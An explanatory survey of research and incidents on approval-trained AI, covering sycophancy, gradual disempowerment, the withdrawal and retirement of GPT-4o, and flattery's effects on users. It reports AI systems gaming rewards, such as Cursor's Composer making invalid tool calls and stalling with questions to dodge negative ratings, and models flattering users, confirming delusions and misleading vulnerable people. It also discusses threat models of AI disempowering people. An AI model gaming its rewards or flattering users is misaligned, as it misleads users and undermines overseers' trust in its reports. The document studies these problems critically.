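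It is also unclear how much of the flattery in existing assistants comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined models whose developers had released every stage of training and found that sycophancy arose mainly before preference training, when the models learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. This doesn't contradict the experiment with simulated users, which began with a finished assistant and added a new source of feedback.

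### What happened with real users

While writing their paper, Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They thought the replies in one case resembled those of their own trained models. This is only suggestive, because lonely or distressed people may be especially drawn to companion chatbots, regardless of how companies train the chatbots.

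Meta's experiment with hearts gives better evidence because it compared versions of the same model in live use. Han and colleagues found the largest rises in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's wish for comfort can most easily conflict with good advice. Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Farewells in the training data had been twice as likely as other messages to receive a heart, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version trained hardest for hearts. Replies from both versions trained for hearts contained about half as many follow-up questions.

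These effects are much milder than encouraging someone to take drugs. Even in the most extreme version, hearts carried less weight in training than helpfulness. The researchers suggested counting a predicted heart only if the reply also scored well for helpfulness, which would rule out a farewell mid-conversation. Their published comparison grouped conversations by purpose and didn't separate vulnerable users from others, so it couldn't have revealed the kind of targeting seen in the simulation.

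*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a longer effort at Meta to make AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. The researchers built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. In week-long tests against the version in use, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged. The main reward came from annotators' judgements of which replies were more engaging. The researchers also predicted users' behaviour, for example whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue chatting, but used these predictions only to help choose training examples. They found these signals noisy and called using them for reinforcement learning an open problem.

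Active users engaged 2.9% less with version 12, and its replies were full of emoji. On conversations from users, the reward model scored these replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but on internal conversations it did so only 43.7% of the time. The team then aimed to keep this preference rate below 65%, and engagement rose again in later versions.

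The team noticed the mistake because it lowered engagement, which they were trying to raise. A version that kept dependent users talking by encouraging their worst habits would have raised engagement and looked like a success. The team also ran separate safety checks, which might have caught the worst examples, but the response measures they list cover things like tone, refusals and formatting, not whether the conversation was good for the user.

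The closest real parallel to the booking assistant is Composer, an agent that the coding-tool company Cursor trains on signals from people using it. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

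Part of Composer's reward also came from the edits it made to users' code. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This resembles an assistant talking a traveller out of a flight it has failed to book, since both models avoid the step that would earn a bad rating. AI Beat (2026), a commentary on the episode, reports that Composer's rate of editing dropped steeply. A company can easily spot such a drop, but would find it much harder to notice a few dependent users getting worse advice than everyone else.

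## 2025 to 2026: the argument extended to whole societies, and first measurements

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people fairly well partly because customers can stop buying from a company, workers can strike and citizens can vote a government out, and partly because institutions needed people's work. If AI does the work instead, people could lose most of their influence without any AI system trying to take it from them.

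A state's need for its people's work protects them, even when nobody intends it to. A government that wants a strong economy has to educate its workers, and a ruler who sends soldiers against a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection may matter more than votes. It is easy to overlook because every country so far has needed its people.

### The economy, culture and the state

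Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay for labour, so people mostly produce things for other people. If AI systems can do nearly any job more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't, and households will lose their main source of income. Companies will then produce for whoever still has money, which could increasingly mean other automated companies. The change may begin before AI can do the work, because people have less reason to learn skills they expect it to replace.

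People could grow richer during this process. Suppose households now spend 70 units in an economy of 100. If their spending doubles while the economy grows tenfold, they buy twice as much but direct only 14% of production. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

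Their account of culture treats beliefs, customs and art as things that compete to spread. Some help the people who adopt them and others exploit those people, but a belief that ruined its believers has usually died out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss things could remove this limit, because a belief could keep spreading among machines while it harmed people.

A small example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

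In this argument, persuasion arises from the same selection pressure as in the best-of-100 calculation. The selection is among versions of news, songs and political ideas, and people show approval by paying attention to a version and accepting it. AI can produce and test far more versions than media companies do today, so it could find people's weaknesses faster than societies learn to resist.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded state to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments need little tax from their citizens and can ignore them. AI could also replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and predict protests early enough to stop them. Elections might continue while AI systems wrote the laws and politicians relied on AI to interpret them.

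The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxes and representation is so important. He thinks ordinary people already have little influence, but agrees that some of what they have comes from the system's dependence on their work.

### How each could weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can use their influence over one another for harm as easily as for good, so governments may not restrain companies, and public opinion may not restrain governments. The tobacco industry, for example, spent its profits for decades on shaping both regulation and public attitudes.

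An attempt to fix one institution can make people more dependent on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains control over much of what voters learn about the government.

People's votes and purchases are weak checks on an institution that helped form their opinions. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit convincing the public that replacing them is progress, and public support then allows it to replace more.

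It is less clear why these links should do harm rather than good. A responsive government could protect people's incomes, and voters with secure incomes could keep the government responsive. The paper argues that the pressure to replace people acts on companies, media and governments at the same time, so none of them keeps working well enough to correct the others. That is plausible if the pressure is strong, but the paper doesn't estimate its strength.

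### Losing control to obedient machines

In Christiano's stories of 2019 and 2021, the AI systems pursue good reports or power instead of what people want. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could happen even if every system did what its owner asked. For example, a manufacturer asks its AI to cut labour costs, a broadcaster asks for more hours of viewing, and a ministry asks for early warning of protests. All three get honest and competent help, and the public loses wages, independent judgement and the ability to protest.

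Critch had already made much of this argument about companies in his story of the production web. Kulveit and colleagues add culture and the state, which might otherwise have held the companies back. Deception is also less essential in their account, because people who understood exactly what was happening might still lack the bargaining power to stop it. Persuasion would still make the loss more likely by keeping people content while they had some bargaining power left.

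### Would property and honest advisers protect people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment story either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. People own the machines, so if machines earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

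Defenders of the paper reply that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on a pension or dividends can't. People may also own things in name only, much as Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs although the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Sceptics of this comparison point out that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually and quietly.

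The critic thinks that people with money will still decide what culture sells. If some people fall for harmful AI-made entertainment, the critic expects others to see them doing badly and copy those who are flourishing. Defenders answer that culture shapes what people want to buy, and that people with almost no money can already influence very rich ones through anonymous social media accounts.

The critic's main argument is that if alignment works, the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies can ask a truthful assistant whether they are about to lose control. There are only a few dozen of them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so they should be able to cooperate. The critic guesses that a future where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

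Defenders respond that an AI system in a ministry would serve the ministry, even against the minister who nominally runs it. Leaders might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, or might knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich for a century and leaves their AI unconstrained afterwards. These replies show how leaders could lose control, but give little reason to think it likely. The argument is stronger for ordinary citizens, who own less and have fewer ways to act on a warning. The critic largely accepts this and suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests.

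The critic's attempt at the best case for gradual disempowerment depends on people choosing assistants that play down bad news. In this scenario, hundreds of companies compete for users with assistants that flatter them in ways they barely notice. These assistants are accurate about anything users can check but reassuring about the distant future. A minority pays for honest assistants, and everyone else treats its warnings as an insult. Those who take the warnings seriously also use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. The critic found this version more convincing than expected.

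It is the version closest to training on approval, since honest advice is available but loses to more pleasant advice. But like Shulman in his reply to Christiano, the critic expects people to use powerful AI to fix such problems as they develop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead disputes an assumption that gradual scenarios share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment could bring governments to power that restrict automation long before it is complete.

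### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 study of sycophancy, and Miles McCain were at Anthropic. Their academic co-authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

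The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less true to their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate rates.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
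|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was under 1% for conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

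These rates are rough. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations and a second rated the rest. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are also so rare that a small error rate could greatly inflate their count. If the second model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the severe cases of distorted beliefs would be false alarms. The first model also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which lowers the estimates.

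The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and sometimes acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had let the assistant shape what they did, typically by sending a message it had drafted, and often regretted it, with some writing "It wasn't me." The true figures are probably higher, because many people never return to report what happened.

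Most often, a user brought a suspicion or a grand idea, the assistant confirmed it ("CONFIRMED", "100%"), and the user built on the answer. The assistant rarely invented things outright, so few of these cases resemble the false flight booking. Anthropic describes the pattern as people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it. That is a fair description of someone who asks for a script to send to an ex-partner, but less so of someone who asks "am I crazy?" and gets false reassurance, because that person was asking to have their beliefs checked.

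Sharma and colleagues also suggest how such habits could add up to the larger problem. People will compete with others who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those who let an assistant decide get more done than those who think things over, more of a society's work will reflect the assistant's judgement. The researchers didn't test this, and they analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track whether anyone became more dependent over months.

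### Which conversations users rated highly

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for disempowerment in beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across topics.

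Ratings fell below average when the transcript showed that users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgements, but stayed above average when it showed that they had adopted a false belief. Approval therefore gave some warning of harm, but only of harm that users could recognise. People who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe in a conspiracy think the assistant helped them see the truth.

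The comparison doesn't prove that users like these replies because they are disempowering. People who click the buttons may not be typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Suppose that, whatever the assistant writes, users who are attached to it give a thumbs-up 90% of the time and other users 70% of the time. If attached users account for half of the flagged conversations and a tenth of the rest, the flagged ones will get 80% approval and the others 72%, even though the replies had no effect on the ratings.

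Whether that matters depends on how a developer uses the ratings. Comparing two answers to the same message would remove the effect of attachment. Reinforcing any reply that got a thumbs-up, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, could make the flagged kind of reply more common even if those replies didn't cause the extra approval.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the releases to explain all of it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. They may also send fewer complaints as models make fewer basic mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

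The study also tested whether a reward model had learned users' apparent preference for disempowering replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answers. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. So the reward model didn't favor them as strongly as the raw ratings suggest users do, but it didn't select against them either.

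In one of these prompts, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model gives 0.838 to a reply that orders the user to stop and eat, and −0.139 to one that offers the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers count the first reply as disempowering, though many people would call it the more helpful answer.

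## 2025 to 2026: GPT-4o, from the April update to retirement

Anthropic examined its users' ratings but did not report training a model on them. OpenAI trained on its users' clicks, and in April 2025 it released the resulting version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI or people who worked there.

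### What changed in training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one model. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects what the model learns.

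The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an added reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points less than a frank one on the main signal and 3 points more on users' clicks. If the clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery earns more when

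3w > 2(1 − w)

which means that w must be above 40%. At a weight of 30% training discourages flattery, and at 50% it encourages it, although users' tastes haven't changed.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

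OpenAI called its fuller explanation of 2 May an early assessment. It hasn't published the training data, the weights or the results of training the same model without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused. It's also unclear how new the use of clicks in training was. OpenAI described them in its first post as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, but said in its second that the April update had introduced an additional signal based on them.

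### How the update passed review

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how the company chose this version. Engineers built many candidates with slightly different recipes, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

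Approval therefore influenced the result twice, first in training and again when OpenAI chose between the trained models. Choosing between models is like picking the best of 100 answers, except that each candidate is a whole model. That choice could have favoured a flattering version even if OpenAI had never trained on clicks.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

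The last check was an informal "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but the second makes the warning sound much clearer.

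OpenAI chose favourable results from users over a few experts' impressions and released the model. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

### Three days to the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes the chatbot reassuring people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

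Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, three days after completing the rollout, it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

The approval data had reassured OpenAI before the release, but the warnings came from testers' impressions and public complaints. OpenAI says it also monitored "user feedback" that weekend, but does not say whether thumbs-down clicks had risen.

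OpenAI also hasn't explained why the public objected to something test users had liked. The average test result may have hidden a minority who hated it. Flattery is also easier to recognise when repeated or aimed at someone else. A person who hears that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see strangers getting the same praise for absurd plans. Test users judged their own conversations, but after the release people could compare screenshots.

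OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

These rules address the actual mistake, which was to release the update because of good figures despite a warning. OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with falsehoods they keep believing.

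### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI said the earlier version gave "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a late-March version known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. But GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

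The problem with GG had not shown up in users' votes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that GG had just reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by such votes.

GG is the best available evidence on whether people would have noticed a subtler change. It was in use for about a month before HH without provoking a comparable public outcry. But there were private signs of trouble in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders were pleased with ChatGPT, so a system that counted only complaints would have missed them.

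Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT had told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

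These cases don't show how much harm either version caused. The reporters had no comparison group, people already in difficulty may turn to a chatbot, and at least one of the conversations that ended in a death had begun before GG appeared. But the cases do show a kind of harm that an A/B test would be unlikely to reveal. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If the new version made all seven worse, some might still rate it more highly, and even if they all disliked it, the average result would barely change.

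OpenAI can catch a problem quickly if it already tracks the right measure. According to its *Model Release Notes*, in June 2025 the company began withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. But The Decoder reports that the company had said it lacked good methods for tracking subtle personality changes at scale.

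On 16 March 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, to reduce a less obvious habit, "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases could keep people chatting without flattering them. OpenAI didn't say how its staff had noticed the habit or whether training on approval had caused it.

The April flattery fits the definition of unplanned manipulation reasonably well, if OpenAI is right about the cause. It misled people about their own ideas, and nobody at the company seems to have wanted that. But ordinary users recognised it within hours, so it is a poor match for the late stages of Christiano's stories, where people can't recognise the problem even when someone points it out. GG and the private crises are a closer match, because the people affected often thought the conversations were going well.

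### August 2025: users ask for GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, its old conversations opened in the new model.

Users protested on Reddit and X, and the next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, but free users could not. OpenAI restored the model even though it had acknowledged, shortly before the launch, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

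In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it as a tool. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, compared with 14.9% of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't represent all of GPT-4o's users.

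Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Nearly 23,000 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
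| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Most of these reasons would make sense even if GPT-4o had never flattered anyone. A writer may prefer one model's prose, and paying customers may reasonably expect notice before a company removes part of a service. Comfort can also be a real benefit. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. For those most attached to it, she compared losing it to losing a friend.

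Someone GPT-4o had helped and someone it had misled could both write that it understood them and that GPT-5 felt cold. The protest therefore shows how much these users valued the model, but not how good it was for them. To find that out, researchers would have to track how users' lives went as well as their opinions of the model, ideally comparing similar people who had used different models.

In September OpenAI started moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. This was a way to protect vulnerable users without withdrawing the model, but it became another grievance in the protest.

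OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to make its newer models more appealing. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Later that month, while pursuing this growth, OpenAI added a section to its rules for model behaviour that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance.

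### Retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

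OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1% represented. Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had reported hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make it several hundred thousand. Only paying users could still select GPT-4o, so the percentage also understates its popularity among them. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

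Posts in Wu's collection peaked around the day of the retirement, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision. Some organisations kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use a version of the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and some of GPT-4o's supporters used that access to try to build their own copies.

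## 2025 to 2026: whether users, competitors and regulators correct the problem in time

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of the first complaints. If companies usually withdraw misleading AI this quickly, the slow-failure accounts are too pessimistic. Customers who get bad advice leave for rivals that advertise honest answers, and people who suffer serious harm sue. A company that buys AI for thousands of staff can test several models first, so developers whose models make things up should lose large contracts. Shulman also argued, in reply to Christiano, that people could use fairly well-aligned AI to find and fix such problems.

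Users, competitors and regulators can correct the problem only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the AI system and finds a better alternative, all before the harm becomes hard to reverse.

The process can fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest assistant keeps 700 of every 1,000 people who try it, and a flattering one keeps 800. The flattering assistant then seriously misleads 200 of its 800 users. If half of those 200 notice that something went wrong, half of those who notice blame the assistant, and half of those who blame it know of a better one, 25 people leave. The flattering assistant still has 775 users. It would lose its lead only if more than 100 people left, which would require the share at each step to be about 80% instead of half.

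### Services whose quality users can't judge

Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) describes a scheme in which buyers know in advance what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before paying, and find out how good a wine is by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

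Repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that brake shoes fitted too early work just as well as ones the car needed, so a good result doesn't prove the repair was necessary. A bad result doesn't prove bad service either, since a wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may still start to hurt.

AI assistants provide services of all these kinds.

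| What the assistant provides | When the user can judge it |
|---|---|
| Tone, speed, price | At once |
| A booking, a working program | Soon, on using the result |
| Medical or investment advice | Perhaps later, though luck and other causes obscure the result |
| Advice about a quarrel, a view on a political question | Often never |

The false flight booking is like the wine, because a real traveller would discover the lie at the airport or sooner and would probably stop using the assistant. Advice about a quarrel is a credence good. If a user follows the advice and their sister stops speaking to them, they can't know what an apology would have achieved.

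Economic models differ on whether markets can keep sellers of credence goods honest. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who differ in patience and in how hard they find it to look for another supplier, and show that the market never settles into a state without fraud. According to *The information paradox in a monopolist’s credence goods market* (2021), however, earlier research found that even a monopolist will be honest if it is legally liable for insufficient treatment.

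Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested these ideas in laboratory markets. Liability made the markets work much better, while letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the markets more efficient unless sellers were also liable. This weakens the argument that honest rivals will solve the problem by themselves.

AI is easier to test than car repair, because researchers can ask a model thousands of questions and check its answers against the truth, whereas nobody can take the same car to the same mechanic a thousand times. Users can learn something about a model's quality from these tests that they couldn't learn from their own conversations. The tests work best on questions that have a correct answer, and questions about a family quarrel rarely do.

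### Users who liked hearing that they were right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave 11 models about 3,000 requests for this kind of personal advice. The requests already had human answers from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists. Among the human answers that clearly approved or disapproved of the person's actions, 39% approved, compared with between 77% and 94% of the models' answers.

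The paper states that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated, but the difference is in percentage points. An earlier version with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), lists the counts for each model. Those counts work out to an average approval rate of 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

The figure of 49 is probably an average over three sets of prompts. The gap on requests for advice was 48 points. The models also approved of 51% of Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and of 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

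The models had to choose one of two verdicts on the Reddit posts. The percentages for requests for advice and for harmful acts leave out the majority of answers, which took no clear side. When all answers to the requests for advice are counted, people openly disapproved in about 19%, and no model did so in more than about 7%. Much of the difference therefore comes from models criticizing less often than people do. The people who answer on Reddit may also be blunter than a friend would be.

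Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Few seem to have noticed the bias. In written comments, 7% described the approving chatbot as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one.

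At least in the short term, users prefer the flattering product. The experiment's main weakness is that it had no balanced adviser. The alternative to flattery was a chatbot that insisted users had behaved badly, which is unpleasant to talk to and which few companies would sell. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The experiment doesn't show whether users would also prefer flattery to tactful, balanced advice, or whether they would tire of flattery after a month.

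Customers can also push a company away from honesty. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If he is right, the developers planned that flattery in response to user feedback.

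Some evidence suggests that customers can choose a less approving model. On the Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster, the models' rate of approving of the poster ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder. Gemini was also among the least approving of harmful acts, at 25%, while DeepSeek's model approved of 71%. A company could advertise a low score, but that would attract only people who want an assistant that disagrees with them.

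### Friendliness and accuracy

Companies also compete by making their chatbots friendly. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether this makes a model less accurate. A 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the details. The researchers had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style without changing the content, then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

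The warm models' error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher across four sets of questions. The original models had been wrong on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the set. Among the four sets, the increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points. The average increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user sounded sad. The Indian Express' *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* reports the same averages from the published paper, and the 60% in its title is the relative increase.

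The researchers also trained two of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models were about as accurate as before, and sometimes more accurate, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors, rather than retraining in itself.

Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest did worse on one test. This makes the problem harder to correct, because a company that relied on those tests could release a warm model without noticing the damage, and a corporate customer comparing published scores wouldn't notice it either.

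Nobody trained these models on approval. They show how a company could make a product less truthful just by choosing a style it expects customers to like. But the rewriting instructions specified "validating language" as well as warmth, so the models may have learned to validate false beliefs along with feelings. A developer might avoid much of the problem by training on friendly replies that also correct the user.

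It is also uncertain how much customers want warmth. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imaginary disputes, telling people they were right made them rate the answers more highly and want to return, but a warm, informal tone did not reliably do either.

### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what competition does when the audience never learns the truth. They trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 different people, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

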